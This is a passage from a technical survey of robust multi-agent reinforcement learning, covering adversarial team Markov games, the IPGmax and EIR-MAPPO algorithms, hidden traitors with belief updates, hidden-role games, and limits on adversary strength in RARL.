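In the coin game, two defenders flipping fair coins are in a Nash equilibrium only if the adversary flips a fair coin too. The defenders earn 1/4 whether the adversary chooses heads or tails, so every adversary policy is a best response. But if the adversary always chose heads, either defender could raise the team's reward to 1/2 by always choosing heads. Against a fair coin, each defender earns 1/4 whatever it does alone, so no one gains by deviating. The two defenders could still earn 1/2 if both switched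 to heads, but a Nash equilibrium rules out only profitable deviations by a single player.

An equilibrium that gives the team its maximin value is at least as good for the team as any other Nash equilibrium. In any equilibrium, the adversary plays its most damaging response to the team's policies, so the team receives exactly what those policies guarantee. The maximin value is, by definition, the largest such guarantee.

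Von Stengel and Koller's theorem covers games with finitely many actions, but motor torques are continuous. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the existence result to some infinite games, under conditions that include compact and convex strategy sets. The equilibrium in these games doesn't require randomisation.

Computing a team-maxmin equilibrium is hard. Basilico and colleagues cite a proof that even when two teammates face one adversary, each player has $m$ actions and every reward is 0 or 1, approximating the team's value to within $3/m^2$ is intractable. The equilibrium probabilities can also be irrational, so they can't always be written exactly as fractions.

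One method searches systematically over simple mixtures. For two teammates with ten actions each and an error of at most 0.1, it would have to try more than $2^{87}$ combinations. Another method uses a linear program to optimise one teammate at a time against the adversary while the others stay fixed. This is fast but can get stuck on a suboptimal solution. Suppose both defenders in the coin game start by choosing heads with probability 0.1. The first defender raises its probability to 0.9, which increases the guarantee from 0.01 to 0.09. After that, neither defender can increase the guarantee alone, although it would be 0.25 if both chose heads with probability 0.5.

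### Adversarial team Markov games and IPGmax

Because the best equilibrium is too hard to compute in general, Kalogiannis and colleagues look for any Nash equilibrium of an adversarial team Markov game. The six robots play a game of this kind. It has finitely many states and actions, and every agent observes the state. Each agent's policy depends only on the current state, and the honest agents randomise independently.

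Their algorithm, IPGmax (for "independent policy gradient" and "max"), works as follows:

1. Give the honest agents any starting policies.
2. Compute an exact best response for the adversary by solving the Markov decision process it faces.
3. Let every honest agent take one small gradient step on its own action probabilities, treating all other policies as fixed. If the step leads outside the range of valid probabilities, move to the nearest valid point.
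4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds. Pick one of the rounds at random and keep the honest agents' policies from it.
5. Solve a linear program to find the adversary's final policy.

The honest agents are climbing the function $\phi(x) = \min_y V(x,y)$, where $x$ stands for all their policies, $y$ for the adversary's, and $V$ for the team's reward. This function has kinks where the adversary's best response changes, so its slope may not shrink to zero near a maximum. Kalogiannis and colleagues therefore measure progress with a smoothed version, the Moreau envelope:

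$$\phi_\lambda(x) = \max_{x'} \left\{ \phi(x') - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\|x - x'\|^2 \right\}.$$

It searches near $x$ for a better policy $x'$ but penalizes distance from $x$. If the best $x'$ under this penalty is very close to $x$, then $x$ is nearly stationary, meaning that no small change would improve the guarantee much. The paper's central result is that any nearly stationary $x$ forms an approximate Nash equilibrium with some adversary policy.

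In the coin game, suppose both defenders start by choosing heads with probability 0.2. The adversary's best response is heads, so both defenders raise their probabilities. With a step size of 0.01, they reach 1/2 after about 90 rounds. The adversary then switches between heads and tails, and the defenders stay within about a step of 1/2. If they start with different probabilities, the difference shrinks by 1% per round. Updating simultaneously thus keeps the defenders from getting stuck as they did when they took turns.

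At this stage, the adversary's latest best response is always heads or always tails. Neither forms an equilibrium with the fair coins, which is why the algorithm needs its last step. For single-round games, Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, use the following linear program, written here in terms of the team's reward $U$:

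$$\min_{y,z} \sum_{i=1}^n z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i \ge \sum_b y(b)\, U(a_i, x_{-i}, b) \ \text{ for every agent } i \text{ and action } a_i.$$

$y(b)$ is the probability of the adversary's action $b$, and $x_{-i}$ is the policies of everyone in the team except agent $i$. $z_i$ is the most that the team could earn if agent $i$ alone changed its action. The program finds the adversary policy that minimizes the sum of the $z_i$. Against two fair coins, $z_i$ is the larger of $y/2$ and $(1-y)/2$, where $y$ is the probability of heads, so the program gives the correct solution, $y = 1/2$. The program for Markov games uses the same idea but also accounts for how often the adversary visits each state.

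### Running time and comparison with RARL

IPGmax finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states, the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, $1/\varepsilon$, and the sum of the players' numbers of actions. For the six robots, that sum is 60, while the matrix game of the central controller has a million entries per state. (The calculation assumes a way to simulate the adversary's environment efficiently, because a full table of rewards would itself grow exponentially with the team.)

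Polynomial doesn't mean fast. The number of rounds in the proof is

$$T = \frac{512\, S^8 D^4 \left(\sum_k A_k + B\right)^4}{\varepsilon^4 (1-\gamma)^{12}},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A_k$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions of honest agent $k$ and the adversary, and $D$ grows if the starting distribution covers some states poorly. For the coin game with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $D = 1$, this is about $7 \times 10^{21}$ rounds, though we have just seen that a hundred are enough in practice.

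Like RARL, IPGmax alternates between the two sides and uses policy gradients, but it differs in three ways that matter for the proof. First, it computes the adversary's best response exactly instead of giving the adversary a fixed number of updates. Second, the honest agents take only one small step before the adversary responds again, while RARL's protagonist may take many steps against a frozen adversary. Third, IPGmax picks a random round and then computes a separate adversary policy, rather than returning the latest policies. The first two changes also made the double-loop method work for linear systems.

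The changes do more than simplify the proof. Kalogiannis and colleagues cite earlier work that found standard learning dynamics, including gradient descent, can fail to settle at a randomised equilibrium even in team games with two actions per player.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

At a Nash equilibrium with value $w$, the adversary is playing a best response, so no other adversary policy can push the team's reward below $w$ while the honest agents keep their policies fixed. This holds even if the adversary remembers the whole history. With an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, the guarantee is $w - \varepsilon$. These guarantees don't depend on the adversary's policy from the linear program, which is used to show that no honest agent could do better against that adversary by changing only its own policy.

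Unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, $w$ depends on which equilibrium the team finds. The coin game with two defenders has the equilibrium worth 1/4, but it also has one worth 0, in which both defenders always choose heads and the adversary always chooses tails. Neither defender can gain by switching to tails alone, because the other still fails to match. Basilico and colleagues prove that the worst equilibrium can be worse than the team-maxmin equilibrium by an arbitrarily large factor, even in games this small.

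IPGmax can return this bad equilibrium. If both defenders start at "always heads", the adversary responds with tails and both defenders' gradients are zero, so they never move. In the coin game, only this start and its mirror image, "always tails", fail. In other games, IPGmax reaches bad equilibria from a region of starting points.

The beam with high handles worth 2 and low handles worth 1 is an example. It counts as an adversarial team game because we can add an adversary that has only one action and therefore no influence. If the robots choose the high handles with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their expected reward is $2pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. Its slope is $3q - 1$ with respect to $p$ and $3p - 1$ with respect to $q$. If both probabilities start below 1/3, both slopes are negative, and the robots learn to use the low handles. This guarantees them a reward of 1, although they could have guaranteed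 2 by using the high handles.

A designer can run the algorithm from many starting points, compute the adversary's best response to each result, and keep the team with the highest guaranteed payoff. This helps in small games, but because the team-maxmin problem is computationally hard, no practical number of restarts is sure to find the best equilibrium in every game.

### The cost of precision and learning from samples

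Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that finding any equilibrium of a single-round adversarial team game to high precision is complete for the class CLS (continuous local search). Roughly, these are problems that an algorithm can solve by repeatedly improving a continuous function, though the number of improvements may be exponential. A fast algorithm for finding these equilibria would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in CLS, which researchers consider unlikely.

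This hardness result is compatible with the running time above, which is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ rather than in the number of digits of precision. The gradient method needs a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, so each additional decimal digit takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Under the hardness result, no algorithm can run in time polynomial in the number of digits unless every problem in CLS can be solved in polynomial time. Linear programming achieves this for two-player zero-sum games. The hardness proof relies on teams whose size can grow, so it doesn't apply to a team of two. For robots, where a reward within 1% of equilibrium is usually good enough, the distinction matters less than the choice of equilibrium.

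A more practical limitation is that IPGmax requires the rewards and transition probabilities, in particular for its final linear program. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) removes this requirement with an algorithm in which each agent sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. The number of samples is again polynomial in the size of the game, the effective horizon and $1/\varepsilon$, and depends on the sum of the numbers of actions. However, the agents must take turns updating their policies, which requires a little coordination during training.

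The algorithm avoids the linear program by slightly penalizing the adversary for concentrating on a few actions. Suppose both defenders in a single round of the coin game choose heads with probability 0.49. The team then earns 0.2401 if the adversary chooses heads and 0.2601 if it chooses tails, so without a penalty, the adversary's best response is to choose heads every time. Add a penalty of $\frac{\nu}{2}\left(z^2 + (1-z)^2\right)$, where $z$ is the adversary's probability of heads. With $\nu = 0.1$, its best response is $z = 0.6$. As the defenders' probability of heads approaches 0.5, the adversary's best response also approaches 0.5, which is its equilibrium policy.

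In a game with many states, the penalty applies to the adversary's visitation measure, which records how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. For fixed honest policies, the reward is linear in this measure, although it is a complicated function of the adversary's action probabilities. With the penalty, the adversary therefore has exactly one best response, and the function that the honest agents maximise no longer has kinks. But the set of possible visitation measures depends on the honest agents' policies, so the function's slope can still change very quickly, and much of the proof deals with this problem.

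This is the team result closest to RARL's setting, because the players learn from simulated episodes with policy gradients. It still assumes finitely many states and actions, policies with a separate probability for every action in every state, and full observation. Like IPGmax, it guarantees an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one.

### Linear systems when controllers see different things

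In the linear-quadratic games of the previous section, full observation matters more than the number of honest agents. The equilibrium controller $u_t = -K^*x_t$ is deterministic, so if every honest agent sees the whole state $x_t$, each can compute its own part of $u_t$, and the team does as well as a central controller. The guarantees of the double-loop method then carry over unchanged, provided the agents also coordinate their training.

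They don't carry over if the agents see different parts of the state. Witsenhausen demonstrated one reason in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968), with a problem that has two controllers and no adversary at all. The state starts at a random number $x_0$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first controller sees $x_0$ exactly and moves the state to $x_1 = x_0 + u_1$, at a cost of $0.04\,u_1^2$. The second controller sees $x_1$ plus noise with standard deviation 1, and chooses $u_2$ at a cost of $(x_1 - u_2)^2$. (The values 5 and 0.04 are one common choice.)

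The system is linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is normally distributed. A linear policy would be optimal for a single controller that remembered everything it had seen. Here the best pair of linear policies has an average cost of 0.96. The first controller can instead move the state to $+5$ if $x_0$ is positive and to $-5$ if it is negative, at an average cost of about 0.404. The second controller can then almost always tell from its noisy observation which of the two values the state has, so its own cost is close to zero. The total cost is less than half that of the best linear pair because the first controller uses the state to send a message to the second.

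Zhang, Hu and Başar could restrict their search to linear policies because the best linear controller in their problem was also the best of all controllers. Witsenhausen's example shows that for a team, a nonlinear controller can do better than any linear one, even without an adversary.

A search among linear policies also becomes harder. Feng and Lavaei (2019), in *On the Exponential Number of Connected Components for the Feasible Set of Optimal Decentralized Control Problems*, show that the set of stabilising controllers can fall into separate pieces, whose number may grow exponentially with the size of the system. A system with two state variables is enough to see how this happens:

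$$x_{t+1} = p\,x_t + 2y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = -x_t + q\,y_t.$$

The first controller observes only $x_t$ and sets $p$, and the second observes only $y_t$ and sets $q$. The product of the system's two eigenvalues is $pq + 2$, and the system can be stable only if this lies between $-1$ and $1$. So $pq$ must be less than $-1$, which means $p$ and $q$ have opposite signs. Both $(1.2, -1.2)$ and $(-1.2, 1.2)$ stabilise the system, but any continuous path from one to the other passes through a point where $p$ or $q$ is zero, which makes the product of the eigenvalues 2 and the system unstable. If both controllers observed both variables, a path through stable systems would always exist.

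The double loop takes small steps and keeps the system stable, so on such a problem it could never leave the piece where it started. Under the usual assumptions on the costs, the total cost grows without limit towards the edge of instability, so every piece has its own local optimum. The starting controller determines which optima training can reach, much as the starting probabilities determined the choice between the high and the low handles.

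## When the adversary's identity is hidden

In the team games of the previous section, the honest agents knew which robot the attacker controlled. A real team would usually have to find out. RARL's protagonist always faces an adversary, but a robot holding one end of a beam may have either an honest partner or a traitor at the other end, and it can't tell which at the start of an episode. The same policy therefore has to accept an honest partner's help and withstand a traitor's sabotage.

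### Why the physical state is not enough

In the takeover model of Tessler and colleagues, each takeover is independent of the past, so a policy needs only the current state. But if a partner is either honest or adversarial for a whole episode, its past behaviour is evidence about what it will do next.

Suppose the beam is level and halfway across the yard. In one episode, the partner has steadied it at every bump. In another, the partner has let go twice and the robot has barely saved the load. All positions and speeds are the same in both episodes, but the robot should keep relying only on the first partner.

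A belief, meaning the probability of each type given the history so far, supplies the missing information. If a robot thinks its partner is a traitor with probability $b$ and then observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b' = \frac{b\,P(o \mid \text{traitor})}{b\,P(o \mid \text{traitor}) + (1-b)\,P(o \mid \text{honest})}.$$

For a single robot that sees the physical state $s$, the pair $(s,b)$ can then replace $s$, as long as the partner's behaviour under each type depends only on the current state.

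Teams add two difficulties. First, each honest robot forms its belief from its own observations, so two honest robots may disagree about a third or suspect each other. Second, $P(o \mid \text{traitor})$ depends on how the traitor chooses to behave.

### A partner worth relying on

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for relying on an honest partner, $-1$ for relying on a traitor, and 0.4 for working alone. The prior probability that the partner is a traitor is 0.2. A robot that always relies on its partner gets an average reward of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. A robot that treats every partner as hostile, as RARL's protagonist would, works alone and gets 0.4.

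Now add a warning sign, such as a jerk on the beam, that the robot sees before it decides. A traitor produces the sign with probability 0.8 and an honest partner with probability 0.1. The sign appears in 24% of cases, and in two thirds of those the partner is a traitor. Relying would then pay $-1/3$ on average, so the robot should work alone. Without the sign, the probability of a traitor falls to about 5%, and relying pays about 0.89. The average reward is

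$$0.24 \times 0.4 + 0.76 \times 0.895 \approx 0.78.$$

Using the belief therefore raises the robot's expected reward by about 0.18. This assumes that the traitor keeps producing the sign with probability 0.8. If that probability is $q$ instead, a robot that works alone after every sign has an expected reward of $0.552 + 0.28q$, which falls as the traitor becomes more careful and $q$ drops.

| Probability of the sign from a traitor | Probability of a traitor, given the sign | Best average reward if the robot knows $q$ | Average reward if the robot always heeds the sign |
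|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 67% | 0.776 | 0.776 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.608 | 0.608 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.600 | 0.580 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.600 | 0.552 |

Below $q \approx 0.17$, the robot does better to ignore the sign, because heeding it would lose more from abandoning honest partners after false alarms than it would gain from avoiding traitors. If the robot has to commit to a policy first and the traitor can control the sign without penalty, the traitor would show whichever signal the robot trusts more, so the most the robot can guarantee is 0.6, the same as with no sign.

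Beliefs help when imitating an honest robot sets back the traitor's own goal. Suppose the robots carry ten loads, and the traitor does honest work on the first nine and sabotages the last. A robot that relies on it throughout earns $9 - 1 = 8$, twice what it would earn alone. Imitation benefits the traitor mainly if a late load matters much more than the early ones.

### Ex ante and ex interim robustness

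In the formulation of Li and colleagues, types stay fixed for an episode, and the shared value $V_\theta$ depends on the list of types $\theta$. They distinguish two kinds of robust team policy. An ex ante policy weights the types by their prior probabilities $p(\theta)$, whatever has happened so far:

$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\left[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\right].$$

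An ex interim policy uses the updated belief instead:

$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H)}\left[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\right].$$

Here $H$ is the history and $\hat\pi$ is the adversary's policy. The minimum is inside the average because the attacker knows the types and can choose the worst behaviour for each. In the reliance example, the ex ante robot always relies on its partner and earns 0.6, while the ex interim robot earns 0.776.

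The terms are slightly misleading. The ex ante policy does worse because it keeps the prior weights after seeing evidence, not because it is chosen in advance. A designer who chose a complete plan before the episode, including what to do after a warning sign, would also reach 0.776 using only the prior and the two sign probabilities.

Li and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that both kinds of equilibrium exist if the numbers of agents, states, observations and actions are finite, the policies are stationary and the set of types is compact. They consider, for any policies of the other agents, the set of policies that are best for one agent under the worst-case adversary. This set is never empty, and it is convex because the worst-case value is concave in the agent's own policy, so a mixture of two best policies is again a best policy. The set also varies with the other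 agents' policies regularly enough for the theorem to apply. There is therefore a combination of policies in which each is a best reply to the rest. These policies may have to randomise, as in the coin game.

### Does the ex interim policy win in the end?

Li and colleagues mainly compare the ex interim and ex ante policies in the long run. They argue that if there are finitely many types, each with a non-zero prior probability, beliefs converge to the true types as time goes to infinity. From then on, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante policy for every type against a worst-case adversary, which is what they mean by weak dominance.

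Before beliefs converge, this ranking does not hold for every type. With an honest partner, the ex interim robot in the example earns 0.94, because of false alarms, while the ex ante robot earns 1. With a traitor, the ex interim robot earns 0.12 and the ex ante robot earns $-1$. The ex interim robot earns more on average.

Finiteness is a mild condition. Ten agents with at most one traitor give 11 possible lists of types, and any number of traitors gives 1,024. The convergence of beliefs is a much stronger premise, and a non-zero prior isn't enough to secure it. Suppose the reliance decision repeats with a new sign each time, and the robot doesn't see the payoffs. (The histories in Li and colleagues' model contain an agent's observations and actions, but not its rewards.) Convergence can then fail in three ways:

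- The traitor may be indistinguishable from an honest partner. If it shows the sign with probability 0.1, Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 0.2 forever.
- Convergence may take too long. A robot that knows $q = 0.8$ needs about three observations to become 95% sure of a traitor. With $q = 0.15$, it needs about 350. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards that far away have only 3% of their original weight.
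- The robot may have the wrong model of the traitor. If it expects $q = 0.8$ but the traitor shows the sign with probability 0.1, each step typically cuts the odds of a traitor by a factor of about three. After five steps, the robot typically puts the probability of a traitor below one in a thousand.

The label "adversarial" covers every possible policy, including that of a robot that has merely broken down. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, point out that an agent working with unfamiliar partners may have to treat an adversary differently from a partner with little skill. If the team is carrying a beam, a weak robot can still take the light end, but an adversary shouldn't take either end. An agent that labels its partners only as adversarial or not adversarial can't represent this difference.

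Learning the types and the dynamics together is even harder. In a latent Markov decision process, a hidden label selects the dynamics for each episode. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (2026) cites a result by Kwon and others that learning in such processes is exponentially hard without a condition that makes the labels identifiable.

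The dominance argument has another gap, even with perfect beliefs. It assumes that once the types are known, no other joint policy does better than the ex interim equilibrium. The existence proof, however, shows only that no agent can do better by changing its own policy. In the earlier beam example, where high handles are worth 2 and low handles 1, two robots that know each other to be honest are still in equilibrium if both use the low handles, while an ex ante team might have settled on the high ones. The dominance result therefore holds only if the team reaches the best ex interim equilibrium, which the existence proof doesn't guarantee.

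### Guarantees without identifying the traitor

A team might not need to know which members are compromised. Sun and Wang study a learner that has no prior over types and never tries to identify the compromised agents. It observes the planned actions, the states and the rewards, but not the actions the agents actually carry out.

Security regret measures performance in each episode as the best achievable worst-case reward minus the worst-case reward of the learner's policy. It is exactly the sum of return regret and the response gap. Return regret is the best achievable worst-case reward minus the expected reward under the attack that took place. The response gap is that expected reward minus the policy's worst-case reward, which is how far the attack fell short of the most damaging one.

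The learner can't control the response gap. Suppose a robot can hold the beam on its left or right side, and a captured partner can make the beam fall if the robot chooses the dangerous side. During learning, the partner behaves perfectly and every episode earns 1, so return regret is zero, but the robot learns nothing about which side is dangerous. The data are the same whichever side is dangerous, so in at least one of the two cases the robot must choose the dangerous side in at least half of the episodes on average. Sun and Wang prove that no algorithm can avoid this problem, even if the robot knows which partner is captured.

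They also give an algorithm whose expected return regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order $H^2 S\sqrt{AK}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. If the attacker always does the most damage it can, the response gap is zero and the same bound applies to security regret. An attacker that holds back at first therefore makes learning harder than one that attacks at once.

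The algorithm requires a central controller and a planning step that nobody has shown can be done in polynomial time. The constants in its bound are also large. With ten states, ten steps and 100 joint actions, the bound improves on the trivial one only after about two trillion episodes.

### Training with beliefs

To find an ex interim equilibrium, Li and colleagues first extend Shapley's value iteration to beliefs. Their robust Harsanyi-Bellman equation averages the value of the next step over the types, weighted by the updated belief. This value update is again a contraction with factor $\gamma$, so repeating it converges to a unique solution. The proof assumes finitely many possible beliefs, but an endless episode of the reliance example produces infinitely many, because each sign multiplies the odds of a traitor by 8 and each absence of a sign multiplies them by 2/9.

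The practical algorithm is an actor-critic method called EIR-MAPPO. It builds on MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation. In each training episode:

1. Draw the types. With probability 1/2 everyone is honest, and otherwise one random member is the traitor.
2. Run the episode. Each honest agent's policy receives its history and its current belief.
3. Update the honest policy on the experience of honest members, and the adversarial policy on the traitor's.
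4. Update the critic, and train a belief network to predict the true types, which the simulator knows.

The belief network is necessary because applying Bayes' rule requires knowing the other agents' policies, which an agent can't look up after deployment. The network is recurrent, so it can carry information from one step to the next.

Li and colleagues prove that the policies converge to an ex interim equilibrium with probability 1 if the adversary learns on a faster timescale than the honest agents. Daskalakis and colleagues used the same idea for two players. Let $\alpha_n$ and $\beta_n$ be the step sizes of the honest agents and the adversary at update $n$, and let $p$ be the probability that a given agent is the traitor. The main conditions are

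$$\sum_n \alpha_n(1-p) = \sum_n \beta_n p = \infty, \qquad \sum_n \left[(\alpha_n(1-p))^2 + (\beta_n p)^2\right] < \infty, \qquad \frac{\alpha_n(1-p)}{\beta_n p} \to 0.$$

For example, the step sizes $\alpha_n = 1/n$ and $\beta_n = 1/n^{0.6}$ satisfy these conditions. Both are large enough in total to reach any policy and small enough for the noise to average out, and $\alpha_n$ shrinks faster than $\beta_n$.

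The experiments don't meet these conditions. They use fixed, equal learning rates, because a larger rate for the adversary sometimes made training unstable, and give the adversary five or ten times as many updates instead. Li and colleagues regard this as consistent with their proof, but the ratio of the two speeds stays constant when it should tend to zero, and the squares of fixed learning rates don't have a finite sum.

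The proof also assumes a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium, meaning one that training approaches from every starting point, so there can be at most one. No such equilibrium exists in the case of the two handles, because training can end at either. Li and colleagues mention that their own matrix game has two equilibria in deterministic policies. The remaining assumptions include smooth value functions, repeated visits to every combination of state, action and type, and errors that average to zero, which a neural network critic may not satisfy. Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

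### The experiments

Li and colleagues tested EIR-MAPPO on three tasks. In the matrix game, two agents play 100 rounds. They must choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other, so an agent should follow a predictable convention with an honest partner and randomise against a traitor. In Level-Based Foraging, four agents with different skill levels collect food on a 12-by-12 grid. In the StarCraft task, four soldiers fight three, so if one of the four is a traitor, three loyal soldiers face three enemies.

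The baselines are:

- MAPPO and MADDPG, two standard methods for cooperative teams.
- M3DDPG, which trains each agent as if all the others might act slightly against it.
- RMAAC, which trains for errors in observations.
- EAR-MAPPO, an ex ante version of the new method, without beliefs.

Another version, True Type, is given the correct types and serves as an ideal. After training, Li and colleagues froze each team and trained a new adversary to control one member. They repeated this for every member with five random seeds, for a total of 10 attacks on the matrix game and 20 on each of the others. They also tested members that acted at random, members with noisy observations, and adversaries trained against other teams.

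| Task | Highest reward possible under attack | EIR-MAPPO's average lead over the baselines across all threats |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | 50 | 5.81% |
| Level-Based Foraging | 1.0 | 5.88% |
| StarCraft, four against three | 20 | 25.45% |

Against the newly trained adversaries, EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest possible reward on all three tasks and matched True Type. Without an attack, it earned about the same reward as MAPPO, so its robustness came with little or no loss of nominal performance on these tasks. The new adversaries could have learned to mislead the frozen belief network, but the results suggest they didn't. In the matrix game, methods with deterministic policies sometimes scored higher, which Li and colleagues attribute to the players happening to choose a favorable equilibrium.

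In the StarCraft battles, the traitor cannot fire on its own side, but it can still do damage through its movements. On the MADDPG team, it walked away from the fight and drew two teammates after it, leaving the last one to face three opponents. On the EAR-MAPPO team, it stepped forward as if to help. Two soldiers at about half health then retreated, as they would with a real ally covering them, and exposed a weaker one. The EIR-MAPPO team kept concentrating its fire and protecting its weakest members.

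EAR-MAPPO is the most informative baseline, because M3DDPG was designed for continuous actions and RMAAC for a different threat. But the comparison may not isolate the effect of beliefs. The published settings list a feed-forward network for the policies and a recurrent one only for beliefs. If the experiments used these settings, EAR-MAPPO has no memory of what its partners did earlier, and a recurrent policy without explicit beliefs might have reduced the difference in performance.

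The attacks were also limited. Li and colleagues switched off collisions in the foraging task, so a traitor couldn't block anyone's path, and they never tested more than one traitor. Their definitions do extend easily to several traitors, as they say, but two traitors can support each other's deception. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) tested two adversaries on six StarCraft tasks. Its method, MIR3, makes agents less easily influenced by their teammates and was more robust than all of its baselines. In a larger battle of nine against eight, though, MIR3's agents still sometimes failed to attack the same enemy.

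### What communication changes

Honest agents that can talk have another way to expose a traitor, but the traitor can talk too. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in games where an honest majority doesn't know who the traitors are but the traitors know one another. It defines a hidden-role equilibrium as the honest team's best joint strategy against traitors who know that strategy. Formally, it splits each player into an honest and an adversarial version that other players can't tell apart, and takes the team-maxmin equilibrium of the resulting game.

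The coin game shows the effect of different channels. Six robots choose heads or tails, one of them is secretly a traitor, and the team wins only if all six choices match.

| What the honest robots have | Probability of winning |
|---|---|
| No communication, or public messages only | 1/32 |
| Private messages between each pair of robots | 1/7 |
| Known roles and a shared secret coin | 1/2 |

Without communication, five independent defenders win with probability 1/32 whether or not they know who the traitor is. Public messages don't help because the traitor hears them too.

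The team can do better with private messages. Suppose a trusted mediator draws one of 14 patterns at random: all heads, all tails, or one of the 12 patterns in which a single robot differs from the rest. It then privately tells each robot what to play. For a traitor told to play heads, seven patterns are equally likely. The other robots all play heads in one of them and all play tails in another. In the remaining five, an honest robot is the odd one out, so the team loses whatever the traitor does. The team therefore wins in exactly one of the seven, whether or not the traitor obeys.

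If more than half of the players are honest, they can simulate such a mediator with secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic protocols that works even against a traitor with unlimited computing power. Carminati and colleagues use this to compute the value of a hidden-role game in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, private channels exist, and the traitors are a minority controlled by one adversary. The problem is NP-hard if players can only send public messages, and coNP-hard, even with private channels, if the traitors can't coordinate perfectly.

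"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the whole game tree. Six robots with ten actions each produce $10^{30}$ possible sequences in five steps. The method works for games with enough structure to shrink the tree. Carminati and colleagues exactly solved five- and six-player versions of the board game Avalon. With five players and no special roles, the honest side wins 30% of games. Adding Merlin, an honest player who knows who the traitors are, raises this to 67%, even though the traitors can still win at the end by guessing who Merlin is.

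If rewards are never negative, there is a limit to how much a team can lose by not knowing the roles. The honest players can assume the most likely assignment of roles and play accordingly. This guarantees them at least a fraction $p$ of the value they would get if they knew the roles, where $p$ is the probability that the assumption is correct. With one traitor among six equally suspect robots, $p$ is 1/6.

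A secret that only honest members share can remove even this loss. Carminati and colleagues describe a game in which two honest players and one traitor vote for a winner. The honest side wins at most two thirds of the time. But if the two honest players hold cards with different labels, they can win every time by announcing their labels. The traitor can copy only one, so whoever announces a unique label is honest. As with the shared coin, the secret is exposed if the attacker captures a robot that already knows it.

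The order of commitment also matters. If the traitor commits first, the honest players can agree on a long passphrase that it doesn't know and announce it together at the start, which reveals the traitor. With private channels, the minimax value therefore equals the value with known roles. In the coin game, the minimax value is 1/2 and the maximin value is 1/7. Alternating training can give misleading results for the same reason. While the adversary is frozen, the honest agents may learn a greeting that it doesn't return. They will appear able to identify adversaries until one trains against them and learns the greeting.

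## How strong the adversary may be

The honest agents can learn from an adversary only if their choices still affect the outcome. This is why Pinto and colleagues limit the adversary's force in RARL. They warn that very large forces bias the sampling of training episodes and make learning unstable. The best limit depends on the robot and the stage of training, because a push that a trained walker easily withstands may knock over an untrained one every time.

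### Regulating a disturbance

In a zero-sum game, the adversary has little reason to use less than its full force. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) trained a simulated car to keep or change lanes while an adversary disturbed its acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum values. Some protagonists became too cautious, while others failed early in training and never recovered, or overfitted to an adversary that always used the maximum disturbance.

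Their remedy is to reward the adversary for keeping its disturbances small. Its reward becomes $-r + r_c$, where $r_c$ is a bonus of 3 per step for each of the two disturbances that stays below its limit. Against a weak protagonist, small and large disturbances do about the same damage, so the adversary keeps them small to get the bonus. As the protagonist improves, the adversary needs larger disturbances to do any damage.

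The bonus is the same for every disturbance below the limit, but it indirectly favours smaller ones because the adversary draws its disturbances from a normal distribution. The adversary loses the bonus half the time if the mean is at the limit, but only about 16% of the time if the mean is one standard deviation below it.

The bonus is also large enough to change the adversary's goal. The protagonist receives at most 3.5 per step, so an adversary that collects both bonuses gets at least 2.5 per step while the car stays on the road. The adversary gets 5 for a crash, but a crash ends the episode, which can last 200 steps. The adversary therefore does better by making the car drive badly than by crashing it, although Ma and colleagues wanted it to cause failures with the smallest possible disturbance. A bonus of 3 still gave the best results of the values they tried.

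Ma and colleagues combined the bonus with RARL and with neural fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour. With the bonus and fictitious self-play, the car never crashed, either under random disturbances or against a newly trained adversary. Ordinary training was nearly as safe under the random disturbances, but not against the new adversary. When they changed the car's steering response or axle distances, most of the robust methods did worse than ordinary training in both reward and safety. Only the combination of the bonus and fictitious self-play was safer than ordinary training, with slightly lower reward.

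Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, constrain the players instead of changing their rewards. They point out that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. Their constraint comes from H-infinity control. In its standard form, a dissipation inequality requires a non-negative function $V$ of the state, comparable to stored energy, such that

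$$V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t) \le \gamma^2 \|w_t\|^2 - \|z_t\|^2,$$

where $w_t$ is the disturbance and $z_t$ the error. If we add this up over all steps, the intermediate values of $V$ cancel. For a system that starts with $V = 0$, the total squared error is then at most $\gamma^2$ times the total squared disturbance, which is the H-infinity bound again. The advantage of the inequality is that it applies to one step at a time.

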